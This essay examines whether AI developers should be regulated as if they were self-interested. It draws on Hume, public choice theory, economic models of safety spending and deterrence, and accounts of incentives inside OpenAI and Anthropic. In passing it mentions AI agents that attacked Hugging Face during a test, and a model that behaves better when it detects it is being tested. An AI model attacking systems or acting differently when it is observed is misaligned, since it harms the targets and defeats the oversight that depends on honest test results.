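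Attention to motives can also distract from the risk itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing sceptics of technological doom, complains that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" have overshadowed careful study of the risk. The essay doubts that the agents which attacked Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but argues that software can do terrible damage without any. LeCun says the agents did exactly what their instructions asked, and that the attack was entirely preventable because OpenAI had designed the test environment so badly. Amodei sees the same incident as a reason to slow down. To decide between them, one would want to know how the test environment failed and whether a better one would hold against a more capable model. Knowing that LeCun has a stake in AMI Labs and that Amodei holds $20 billion of Anthropic shares doesn't help answer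 either question.

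## The case for writing rules as if developers were self-interested

Tallarita took the idea of designing rules for the worst case from James Madison, but it is older than Madison. The Scottish philosopher David Hume took it from earlier political writers in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. They held that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Otherwise, they argued, people's liberty and property would have no security, because they would depend on the good will of rulers. Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the US constitution, later borrowed the maxim from Hume.

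Hume did not think that most people were knaves, and he found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact." He explained this by arguing that people behave worse in groups. Concern for their honour restrains them in private life, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else. An AI company is a group of this kind. An executive who understates a danger may lose outsiders' respect, but colleagues whose shares depend on the next release may well approve.

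Hume also argued that a senate does what most of its members want, so if self-interest sways the majority, the whole senate acts as though nobody in it cared about the public. Suppose a company's board has seven directors, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of voting for his own financial interest. A majority will then do so about 71 percent of the time. If each director's chance is 40 percent, the majority's falls to about 29 percent. Voting exaggerates whichever tendency is more common, so it makes a board more self-interested than its members only if they were already more likely than not to vote for their own interests, as Hume assumed they were.

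Hume's main example, the House of Commons, relied on honesty as well as self-interest. The House controlled the money that the king needed and could have taken over the whole government. Hume thought it held back partly because the king had many paid offices to hand out, which gave most members a personal reason not to weaken him, and partly because the honest members supported him. Opponents called this use of offices corruption. Legislators can apply the same method to a company by giving its employees an interest that differs from their employer's, for example by rewarding whistleblowers.

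### How much selfishness public choice theory needs

Economists, chiefly James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, turned Hume's supposition into a research programme in the 1950s. Its premise, as Jane Shaw explains in the encyclopedia entry *Public Choice Theory*, is that voters, politicians and officials have some concern for others but act mainly out of self-interest.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy*, Buchanan (1986) needed only to assume that economic self-interest, such as wealth, income or social position, is "a positively valued 'good'" to the person choosing. He said this assumption "does not place economic interest in a dominating position," and it doesn't accuse anyone of evil motives. *Public choice economics* (2017), an article from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, quotes the passage against the historian Nancy MacLean, who had written that Buchanan's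 school assumed people always act for personal gain.

Nearly everyone at an AI company would meet Buchanan's condition, including people who would give up a fortune to prevent a disaster. His premise supports the prediction that developers will skip fewer safety tests if the fine for skipping them rises, provided the fine doesn't weaken their other reasons for testing. But a legislator can't work out how large the fine must be without also assuming how selfish developers are. If she supposes they are all knaves, she doesn't have to rely on anyone's conscience.

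She also has to make the same assumption about the people who enforce the rule. Econlib's *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter by Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, argues that economists should use one model of human behaviour for markets and politics alike. If they assumed selfish traders and selfless officials, they could not tell whether a change in results came from the institutions or from the assumption. In AI policy, this means that an inspector may hope for a job at the company she inspects, and a minister may want the next big model to launch in his country. A law that works only if inspectors are saints has failed the test that its author set for developers. (Brennan and Buchanan published a moral worry of their own about this approach in 1988.)

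Rules that assume self-interest don't always last. Shaw mentions a US law of the 1980s that limited federal spending and enforced the limit with automatic cuts, so that it would not depend on politicians' restraint. She credits the law with at least a temporary effect. But Congress could rewrite it, a problem with any rule written by people it is meant to bind.

### Munger's defence

In 1991 the political scientist Leif Lewin argued from evidence in several Western countries that voters, politicians and officials often act for the public good. Michael Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, called this evidence valid and important but denied that it refuted public choice theory. He said public choice theorists ask what would happen if people were self-interested so that they can design institutions for that case. The reason, according to a review of Buchanan's work in the Los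 Angeles Times (1988), is that we most want protection from other people's selfishness.

Munger imagines travelling back in time to show James Madison the new evidence and suggest dropping the separation of powers. Madison replies that how people often act is not the problem. Munger also has him say that designers must assume something everyone knows to be false, namely that people sometimes act on their ambition. That wording is wrong, because people obviously do sometimes act on their ambition, and the false claim is that they always do. Madison needed to believe only that some officeholders would be ambitious and that nobody could reliably pick them out in advance.

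The defence justifies assuming self-interest when designing rules, but not when forecasting what people will do. Buchanan and Tullock accepted this limit in *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (Econlib). They wrote that the economic theory of markets predicts well only to the extent that economic interest guides the people in them. Someone who predicts that Anthropic will abandon a safety commitment because companies are selfish therefore needs evidence about Anthropic.

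Munger also describes the limits of assuming self-interest. He writes that "Homo economicus", the purely self-interested person of economic models, "is a sociopath." If everyone asked at every moment whether they could get away with cheating, the cost of policing agreements would overwhelm any society. The same is true inside an AI company, where no regulator can watch every training run. Even a strict law relies on thousands of employees recording test results honestly when nobody is checking.

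### Do investors leave only profit-maximisers at the frontier?

Hermle and Reuel make a stronger claim than Munger's. In an essay on AI companies' policy work, which they wrote after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back, they argue that leading developers must act as profit-maximisers whatever their founders believe. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A developer that cares about safety has to stay at the frontier in order to understand the newest models and attract good researchers.
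2. Staying there takes an enormous amount of computing power, which only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors will pay for.
3. Those backers want the highest return, and would rather fund a rival than a developer that might hold back a finished model for altruistic reasons.
4. A careful developer must therefore chase profit as hard as any other, or lose its funding to one that does.

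People who assume developers are self-interested conclude that outsiders should expect little from the companies' safety policies and unusual boards, and should treat their policy teams as lobbyists. They also would not base laws on those safety policies, because the companies would then have chosen which measures legislators considered first. They expect more from technical safety research, because a more reliable model is usually a better product.

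The third step is doubtful. Investors need a sufficient expected return, which may be well below the highest possible one. Suppose they will fund any developer that can promise 15 percent a year, and a developer expects to earn 25 percent. It can spend the other ten points on tests, delays or anything else its leaders care about and still get funded. Competition for funds narrows that margin, but removes it only if rivals offer investors more and there is too little money to fund every developer. Anthropic's shares opened about a third above their offer price in November 2026, so investors would apparently have accepted worse terms than they got. OpenAI, which met weak demand for a larger funding round, probably has a smaller margin.

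Hermle and Reuel's best example is Microsoft, which nearly took most of OpenAI's staff and computing power within hours of the quarrel over Altman. The episode shows that a backer can defeat a board, but the fight was about who would run the company, so it doesn't show that Microsoft would have objected to a delayed release or a bigger safety budget. "Profit-maximising" also doesn't specify the period over which a company maximises profit. A developer thinking about the next twenty years might delay a model that one thinking about the next two quarters would release.

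The argument shows that developers face strong pressure to make a profit, but not that every surviving developer maximises it. That pressure is enough reason for a cautious legislator to write rules as if they all did. She can believe that Anthropic has room to be careful today and still want a rule in place for when its backers lose patience and press for profit.

### What profit-maximisers would spend on safety

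Even a company that cares only about profit will spend something on safety, because accidents cost money. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), Nikita Tsoy works out how much such companies would spend and where they would spend too little. In his model, one provider supplies a language model to at least two competing firms, which use it in their businesses. His example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation.

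Everyone in the model maximises profit:

- Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − its own safety spending
- Each firm's profit = sales − production costs − cost of accidents − access fee − its own safety spending

The provider first chooses its safety spending, then bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. Each firm then chooses its own safety spending and, after that, how much to produce. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, because the provider doesn't fully control what they do with its model.

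Safety spending buys training examples, which make accidents rarer. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of examples the firm buys, and n is the provider's number. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, b measures how expensive the avoidable errors are, and β measures how quickly training removes them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the firm's.

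Each firm buys safety examples, on top of what the provider supplies, until another would cost more than it saves. If a firm wants the equivalent of 150 examples in total and the provider supplies the equivalent of 100, the firm buys 50. When the provider supplies more, the firms save money, and the provider profits only if it recovers some of that saving through its fees.

A provider may not recover enough of what it spends on safety to make the investment worthwhile. Suppose that extra safety training would cost the provider €6 million and save each of ten firms €1 million. The provider's bargaining power lets it capture half of the savings, or €5 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the industry would have been €4 million better off. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do it, but each bargains alone, after the provider has already decided. Tsoy finds that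 the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by usage, because usage fees discourage firms from using the model and leave less profit to share.

The provider doesn't always underinvest. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so each firm is willing to pay for safety partly to get ahead of the others. For the same reason, the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. They may even spend more than would be best for the industry and its customers combined, if enough firms sell similar enough products. Tsoy's condition for this never holds with only two firms. However, his main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers, which he adds in an appendix.

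How regulation changes these results depends on whom it targets. A minimum safety standard for the firms' finished products has no effect if the firms already meet it. A stricter standard raises total safety, and the provider never spends less than before. A minimum for the provider may achieve less than it appears to, because the firms can respond by contributing less. If the law pushes the provider from 100 to 120 in the example above, each firm cuts its contribution from 50 to 30, and the chatbots are no safer. Total safety rises only once the provider's minimum exceeds the firms' own target.

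Larger fines for accidents lead to more safety spending, and so do well-aimed subsidies, though the public pays for those. Stricter standards and larger fines both reduce the profit from using AI, and if the rules were strict enough, firms might give it up or the provider might leave the market. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for some of the accidents. If the regulator merely moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending stays the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

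Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it can't show whether Anthropic would hold back an AI system that might help someone build a biological weapon. But the companies in the model care only about money, and they neglect safety mainly where someone else would get the benefit. This counts against the common assumption that developers who care only about money would neglect safety altogether.

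### Compulsory insurance

Catastrophes are a separate problem because the company responsible could not pay for the damage. If a developer with €10 billion in assets causes €100 billion of damage, it loses at most €10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it only a tenth of the financial incentive for care that it should have. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy insurance against such losses. The insurer would then have a selfish reason to inspect the developer, charge it more for risky conduct, and refuse to cover it if it is reckless.

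Insurance also creates moral hazard, since an insured developer may take less care when someone else bears the cost. The proposal helps only if the benefits of the insurer's inspections outweigh this effect. Trout thinks this is most likely if the requirement covers only catastrophes and a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers the few large developers. He would not let a developer satisfy the law by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

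Critics of the general idea point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or that accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions. Anthropic has told investors that it can't get insurance against a catastrophe, so the law would have to create a market for it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but might well gain from the law.

### What it takes to deter a knave

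Tsoy's assumption of perfect enforcement removes a difficulty that real regulators face, which is catching violations. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would gain €100 million by skipping a safety test, perhaps because it could release a model earlier. These figures are invented, but the EU's AI Act does cap fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of annual turnover for companies of this size. The largest possible fine is therefore €300 million. If p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, a developer that cares only about money will skip the test whenever

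100 > 300p

The chance of detection must reach one in three before skipping the test stops being profitable. Reaching that level would probably require outside audits and employees who feel safe reporting violations. If the regulator can also take away the €100 million gain, a one-in-four chance is enough. Without that power, the chance must rise to about 38 percent if inspectors wrongly fine honest developers 5 percent of the time, because those fines make obeying the law less attractive. If skipping the test were worth €400 million, even certain detection would not deter the developer, because the cap keeps the fine below the gain.

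A developer that cares about harm to others is easier to deter. Suppose skipping the test creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people €50 billion, and running the test would prevent it. The expected harm is €500 million. A developer that weighs other people's losses at a tenth of its own counts this as a €50 million cost, so the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from one in three to one in six. If it weighs them at a fifth, it has no reason to skip the test even if it would never be caught.

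These results depend on how likely the developer thinks an accident is. If it puts the chance at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it must care ten times as much about other people to behave the same way. This also weakens the argument that executives will try to prevent the worst disasters without a law because they and their families would die too. Fear of death restrains an executive only if he believes in the danger, and having €100 million at stake gives him a motive to doubt it.

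Good intentions can make a developer harder to deter. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent and gives other people's losses the same weight as its own, but also believes that the test would delay it long enough for a less careful rival to win. It might count that delay as €300 million of harm to the world. After adding the money saved by skipping the test and subtracting €50 million for the risk of an accident, it sees a total gain of €350 million, and no fine under the cap would stop it. Hume's knave would obey the law once the chance of detection reached one in three. A legislator planning for the worst case should therefore plan for zealots as well as knaves, and may need the power to block a release as well as to impose a fine.

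The rule also has a cost if the developer would have run the test anyway. Suppose adequate inspections cost the regulator and the developer a combined €15 million, which brings no benefit in that case. If the developer would otherwise have skipped the test, the rule prevents €500 million of expected harm for €100 million in testing, a gain of €400 million before paying for inspections. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance that the developer would otherwise skip the test is above 3.75 percent, so even a legislator who is 95 percent sure that the developer would run the test anyway should vote for it.

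The legislator should be less confident if the rule is expensive for honest developers. If inspections also delayed every release at a cost of €200 million, the rule would be worth having only if the chance of the developer skipping the test were above about 54 percent. The rule would be harder still to justify if inspections weakened the developer's own sense of responsibility. Her vote would then depend on how likely developers are to cheat, so she could no longer set the question of motives aside.

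## The case that incentives steer companies whose staff mean well

Vojta Kovarik argues in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, that a company can take a risk that almost everyone who works there would rather avoid. He thinks a legislator would therefore learn little about how likely a developer is to skip a safety test by asking whether its staff are selfish.

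Kovarik first argues that, in purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. He imagines a company that must either run a 10 percent risk of destroying the world or accept the certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. If the company is worth €100 billion and its value follows its market share, accepting the loss leaves it worth €80 billion, while running the risk leaves it worth €90 billion on average. Judged by its finances alone, the company should run the risk.

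The company's employees would live with the consequences too, so one would expect them to object. Kovarik lists mechanisms that might lead the company to go ahead anyway, none of which requires bad intentions. He expects most of them to arise unplanned, because companies that happen to have them make more money and outlast the others. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied under the essay with his impression of which ones operate there. His reply is one person's guesswork about one company, and studies of responsible-AI staff are a broader check, but he has seen a frontier developer from the inside.

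### How a company can override its staff

Kovarik's list begins with fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a company's leaders to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders. A chief executive who wants to hold back a finished model for three months may feel she has to justify the lost revenue, though nobody would ask her to justify releasing it on time. Kovarik isn't sure how much the duty matters and suspects it may mostly serve as an excuse. It should matter less at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both are public benefit corporations.

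Hiring probably matters more. Suppose the true risk from a project is 10 percent, and five equally able engineers estimate it at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 percent. If only those whose estimate is below 8 percent will take the job, the company hires two engineers whose average estimate is 3.5 percent. Both are sincere, and the recruiter never had to ask them about risk. A company might also favour people too shy to speak up, perhaps describing this as "culture fit".

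Gao calls selective hiring "very real". He writes that many people who fear AI will cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. He also guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues don't take the risk of extinction seriously. His guess supports the selective hiring explanation, but if it is right, OpenAI is a poor example of a company that overrides its staff, because most of them have no objection to override.

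Staff who do fear extinction may still support a risky release because they think losing the race would be riskier. Another commenter pointed out that employees often expect their own company to use its power better than whichever rival would replace it. This could well be true of one company, but people at many competing companies believe it, and they can't all be right.

A company can also make dissent pointless by reassigning anyone who refuses to work on a release and giving the job to someone more willing. Suppose a release will go ahead unless two engineers both refuse to work on it. Each values stopping it at 5. An engineer who complies keeps her position, which is worth 3 to her, and one who refuses alone gets nothing. She should therefore refuse only if she thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that her colleague will too. Both would prefer to stop the release, but they may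 both work on it because neither is confident enough that the other will refuse.

Leeson, in *How much benevolence is benevolent enough?*, describes a similar trap among politicians who care partly about the public. They doubt one another's commitment, so they cater to special interests just as selfish politicians would. He concludes that benevolence makes no difference to policy unless it is total. For the engineers, though, caring more does make refusal more likely. If each valued stopping the release at 10, they would need only a 30 percent chance of support to refuse.

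Gao doubts that OpenAI often fires people for worrying about extinction. The only arguable case he knew of was Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing in 2024, and he thought the circumstances were complicated. He says worried employees more often felt sidelined and chose to leave, but the company loses dissenters that way too.

Dividing work among teams can hide a danger. One team might find that a new model writes good malicious software, another that it behaves better when it detects a test, and a third that customers want it to have unrestricted internet access. Each team would see its own finding as manageable, and only someone who knew all three would want to stop the release. Gao thinks such compartmentalization explains little at OpenAI so far. He says teams in a big company don't talk to each other by default, and that even when they do, changing what they work on usually takes effort from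 someone senior.

Promotion and budgets are easier to observe. If one safety researcher stops the current chatbot from insulting customers and another studies whether a future model might deceive its developers, a promotion committee can see what the first has achieved, so she gets promoted and helps choose the next people to promote. Similarly, Gao reports that safety work gets a large boost if its backers can argue that it will make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in a product already on sale. He thinks this strongly shapes what people choose to study. He doesn't find it sinister, since a company that ignored what was useful to it would waste its resources and fail.

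Kovarik also mentions decision procedures that favour certain views. A company will release more models if it ships each one unless someone proves it dangerous than if it waits until someone shows it is safe, even if the same people make the decision.

He offers all this to show that such a company could exist, and admits that he doesn't know which mechanisms matter most. Overall, they could even make real companies behave more responsibly.

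### Ruthenis's stronger claim

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, thinks a developer's safety teams, policies and good intentions affect its conduct while they require little sacrifice. Whenever one of them seriously conflicts with the company's power or technical progress, he argues, the company weakens or abandons it. The staff then find a reason why this was the responsible course, or they leave. One of his examples is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never received the computing power the company had promised it. Hermle and Reuel reach a similar conclusion based on investors' demands, but Ruthenis's argument would apply even to a company with patient investors.

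An alignment researcher replied that developers mind delays far more than spending. A team that uses 5 percent of the computing power annoys its colleagues a little, while a safety review that delays a release makes them furious. Safety staff can therefore do a great deal of useful work without conflict. This is a good reason for a safety researcher to take the job, but it doesn't refute Ruthenis's claim, because he already expects companies to tolerate work that never delays them.

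To refute Ruthenis, a developer would have to give up something important to its power for the sake of safety, and not regain it through better publicity or a better product. He proposed such a test during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Ruthenis expected Anthropic to give in, openly or gradually, or be ruined. He said he would think better of the company if it kept the partnership on its own terms without later eroding them, or if it was badly hurt by losing the partnership but remained a frontier developer.

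Something close to the second outcome followed. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic defeated one designation in a California court in August but lost its challenge to the other in Washington at the end of September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). It was still seeking a rehearing in mid-November, when it completed the largest share sale in history.

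It is harder to say whether the cost was "great". The Pentagon contract at risk was worth $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), which is about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The loss of business from other contractors could be much larger. The refusal is still decent evidence against the claim that safety commitments always give way. A more cynical reader of Ruthenis's post suggested that Anthropic was only asserting its own power over the government, but a theory that explains both giving in and refusing as a hunger for power can't predict which a company will do.

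### How well-meaning people favour themselves

Kovarik's mechanisms affect people who see the danger but can't stop it, or who never see it. Psychologists have studied another possibility, that people who could see the danger persuade themselves it isn't there. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge evidence and duties in one's own favour, often without noticing.

Public choice theory predicts what governments do well, even though behavioural research finds that officials don't necessarily try to maximise their own gain. *Explaining Self-Interested Behavior of Public-Spirited Policy Makers* (Zamir and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) argues that the theory predicts well for the wrong reason, because well-intentioned officials drift into decisions that suit them while still thinking of themselves as honest, and so behave much as selfish officials would. Zamir's *Refounding Law and Economics* extends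 the argument to economic analysis of law in general, and describes these processes as automatic and mostly unconscious.

If incentives can sway the judgment of people who mean well, a decision that benefits the person who made it is weak evidence of a selfish motive. A safety researcher with unvested shares who reads an ambiguous test result as reassuring may sincerely believe that it is, but her sincerity is not evidence that she read it correctly.

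Well-meaning staff may be more likely to go wrong in decisions that hardly seem moral than in cases of obvious wrongdoing. Feldman (2018), in *Using behavioral ethics to curb corruption*, warns that the situations that seem least problematic can lead good people to behave badly. An engineer who would immediately report an attempted bribe might drop a slow test from the schedule without thinking of it as an ethical choice.

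### Rabin's model and one more test

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin models this kind of self-deception in someone who reasons correctly from the evidence she has. He compares two people who would like to do something that might harm others. One dislikes the harm itself, while the other treats morality as a limit on how she may get what she wants.

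Apply this to a researcher deciding whether to approve a model for release. Let v be what releasing it on time is worth to her, on a scale where the harm done by a dangerous model counts as 1. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the model is dangerous. If she dislikes the harm itself, approving the release is worth

v − q

and she approves whenever q ≤ v. If she treats morality as a limit, approving is worth the full v to her as long as q ≤ v, and otherwise she won't do it. An observer who knew her beliefs could not tell which kind of person she was, because both kinds approve the same releases.

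They differ in what they want to find out. Suppose v is 0.2 and the researcher thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the model is dangerous, so she may approve it. One more test would show whether it is dangerous, and she would cancel the release if the model failed. The model has an 85 percent chance of passing.

| | Value to her without the test | Value to her with the test |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the harm itself | 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 |
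| She treats morality as a limit | 0.2 | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 |

The researcher who dislikes harm gains 0.12 from the test and would give up more than half the value of an on-time release to run it. The researcher who treats morality as a limit loses 0.03 even if the test is free, because she already has permission to go ahead and the test could only remove it. She therefore skips the test and approves the release, and can do so without breaking her own rule despite a 15 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

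Now suppose she starts at 40 percent, which is too high for her to approve the release. She will look for evidence, but a perfect test would clear the model only 60 percent of the time. A weaker test that passes every safe model and catches only five in eight dangerous ones would clear it 75 percent of the time. A pass would lower her estimate to exactly 20 percent, at which point she may stop testing and approve the release. Overall, she again has a 15 percent chance of approving a dangerous model. To a colleague, she would seem to have taken a worry seriously and tested until it was resolved. An auditor might learn more by checking whether her team usually stops testing just after a good result.

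Rabin draws a comparison with a firm that is legally forbidden to sell goods it knows to be hazardous, but whose owner doesn't otherwise mind the hazard. Once the evidence suggests the goods are safe enough to sell, the firm has no reason to investigate further. A law against knowingly releasing a dangerous AI model would have the same weakness unless it also required developers to test.

His remedies follow from the model. Outsiders can make information hard to avoid, for instance by sending a failed test result straight to the board. They can also take away discretion. In one of his examples, believers who must judge beggars by a single crude sign do more good than believers who may weigh everything, provided the sign is right more than 64 percent of the time. The 64 percent depends on payoffs he made up, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed list of tests, which may be cruder than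 a researcher's judgement but harder to skew. People can also decide what they consider acceptable before they know where their interests lie. A developer could set its limit for a dangerous capability before it has a model to sell, though this helps only if its staff can't later talk themselves into a new limit.

An experiment by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues, which Rabin describes, supports this last remedy. Participants negotiated over a legal dispute with real money at stake. Some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the case, and others learned after. Disputes cost far less in the group that read the case first, apparently because its members had formed a view of what was fair before they knew which side they were on.

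Bargaining over a lawsuit differs from approving an AI model, and Rabin concedes that few experiments examine self-serving beliefs about specifically moral questions. Some psychologists have attributed much apparent wishful thinking to ordinary errors of reasoning. Rabin's model also assumes that the researcher doesn't notice, or doesn't mind, how she chooses her evidence. If she felt as guilty about avoiding a test as about causing harm, she would behave just like someone who disliked the harm itself. Rabin also thinks conscience can still influence people despite self-serving bias. At 40 percent, his researcher holds the release until she has found something to reassure her.

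### Olah's statement

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into the inner workings of AI models, has said publicly that every frontier lab, "including Anthropic", works within incentives and constraints that can conflict with doing the right thing. He was speaking at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. However sincere the people involved, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives."

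Olah concluded that the world needs informed critics outside the companies, whom the incentives cannot influence. In an opinion article on the speech, Wagman (2026) paired it with Dario Amodei's remark that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves."

Olah owns billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares, so he was describing pressures that bear on him personally. He risked little by admitting this, since he said it of every developer and it made Anthropic sound candid. The admission is still useful to a legislator, because a company whose co-founder says sincerity is not enough can hardly offer its own sincerity as a reason to do without outside checks. His list also mixes incentives with character. Along with competition for customers, which comes from outside a company, it includes pride and ambition, which the people inside can at least try to resist in themselves.

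### Does anyone remain responsible?

An explanation of this kind can leave nobody to blame. The researcher skipped the test because of the release schedule, her manager set the schedule because the board wanted revenue, and the board wanted revenue because a rival was catching up. Each of these statements may be true. Kovarik himself writes that an AI company could be the most harmful entity in history even if every employee were a decent person. He wants critics to feel free to distrust a company without accusing individuals, but an employee could read the same sentence as an acquittal. (Whether people behave worse once they have such an excuse is a separate matter.)

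One reply is that the choices individuals make within a structure still have effects. According to Gao, people at OpenAI justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. Kovarik answers that replacing a dissenter causes delay, and that the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired them first. He advises employees not to go along with things they oppose.

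The Pentagon dispute shows both sides of this at the level of whole companies. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made a new deal to supply the department, as JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. But the refusal still set the Pentagon back months. In June, its chief technology officer said the move away from Anthropic's systems was only about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

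People also make the structures. Someone at each developer writes the hiring criteria, decides who sees a worrying test result, and chooses whether a release needs proof of safety or only the absence of proof of danger. Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they can't plausibly claim that its internal rules were imposed on them. A leader who is told about a harmful arrangement and keeps it has made a decision, even if the arrangement arose by accident. Rabin notes that negligence law treats ignorance similarly, holding people responsible for making a reasonable effort to find things out.

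A junior engineer has much less power and deserves less blame for a system she can't change alone, but she may be able to change it with others. The two engineers who each feared refusing alone could each sign a pledge that takes effect only if the other signs too. Neither would then risk her job for nothing, and the company would have to deal with both of them.

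## The moral-hazard objection to assuming self-interest in public roles

Some opponents of public choice theory think that explanations like Kovarik's do harm of their own. If everybody expects people in important positions to follow their incentives, those people have less reason to do anything else. The objection borrows the insurance term moral hazard, which here means behaving worse because one no longer expects blame. It applies to public roles, positions in which people expect the holder to decide for the public's benefit and not her own:

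1. Someone in a public role has a duty to decide for others, even when a different decision would suit her better.
2. She keeps to that duty partly because she expects blame if she breaks it.
3. When people treat self-interest in such roles as normal, they blame her less for it.
4. She therefore breaks the duty more often, and the public bears the cost.

How much this matters depends on how many people only just keep to their duty. In a hypothetical group of 100 officials, each could gain 10 from a decision that hurts the public. Guilt would offset between 0 and 10 of that gain, spread evenly across the group, and expected blame would offset another 8. The 20 officials whose guilt is below 2 go ahead. If talk about incentives then reduces the expected blame to 5, the 50 whose guilt is below 5 go ahead. All the extra harm comes from the 30 people in the middle, since the most selfish 20 would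 have gone ahead anyway and the most scrupulous 50 still refuse. Worst-case design leaves out this middle group because it treats everyone as if their guilt were zero.

A rule could make up for the lost blame. An expected fine of 3 would bring the number back to 20, provided the fine didn't also weaken guilt, and an expected fine of 5 would stop even an official with no conscience. The objection is therefore weaker against a legislator who assumes self-interest and then passes a strict law than against commentators who explain everything by incentives and propose nothing. It is also stronger for decisions that no rule can cover, such as how hard to look into an odd test result.

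Blame also restrains people only when they notice they are doing something wrong. If self-serving bias makes a researcher misread a test, she isn't counting on anyone's leniency, so more blame might not change how she reads it.

### Where the analogy with insurance fails

An official who expects the public not to mind has less reason to resist doing a favour for a friend, just as a driver whose car is fully insured against theft has less reason to lock it. The behavioural scientist Sunita Sah sees a similar effect among advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. In *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), she writes that disclosure lets them carry on as before and may also relieve them of guilt and liability, on the principle that the buyer should beware.

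But unlike cynicism, insurance moves a loss from one party to another. When an insured driver's car is stolen, the insurer pays for a loss the driver would otherwise have borne. The official never bore the public's loss, only the blame for it, so lowering the blame is more like abolishing a fine than selling an insurance policy. Insurers can also protect themselves by raising the premium or making the driver pay the first few hundred euros of any claim, but voters who have stopped expecting better from politicians can't protect themselves in these ways.

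Those differences make the problem harder to fix than ordinary moral hazard, but another makes it less certain to arise. Unlike an insurer, who promises to pay, someone who says that all politicians are crooks has promised them nothing and is usually angry with them. A politician who relies on being let off may therefore be badly wrong.

### Kelman, and Brennan and Buchanan

Steven Kelman, a scholar of public management at Harvard, defended public spirit against public choice theory in his 1987 essay *"Public Choice" and Public Spirit*. He thought the theory often described politics inaccurately. He also thought a norm of public spirit helps keep officials honest, and that writers can weaken the norm by saying it doesn't exist.

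A few years later The American Prospect (1994) attacked a proposal that treated self-interest in Congress as normal. Its supporters argued that members could not restrain spending without hurting their own chances of re-election. They suggested being realistic and letting members have modest amounts of "pork", meaning contracts, grants and public works for which they could claim credit at home. In return, Congress might sometimes pursue a broader public interest. The magazine called the argument cynical and traced it to public choice economics. Under the proposal, pork would no longer have counted as a failing, which goes further than predicting that members would want it. Even so, the public could have benefited if the restraint was worth more than the pork.

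In a 1988 law review article, *Is Public Choice Immoral? The Case for the "Nobel" Lie*, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan worried that their own field might erode public confidence in government. The title plays on Buchanan's Nobel Prize and on Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell citizens for the good of the city. A former colleague of Buchanan's who blogs as DBx quotes their answer. They call public choice a "hardheaded, realistic, indeed cynical" model and say that its moral defence depends on using it to improve the rules of politics, not for "preaching to the players". In their view, the theorist's job is to advise citizens on how different rules would work, not to advise governors on how to behave.

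On this view, a legislator comparing two liability laws is justified in assuming that AI developers are selfish. The same justification doesn't cover a columnist who tells safety researchers that everyone knows they are motivated by their shares, because he is lecturing the people whose motives he describes.

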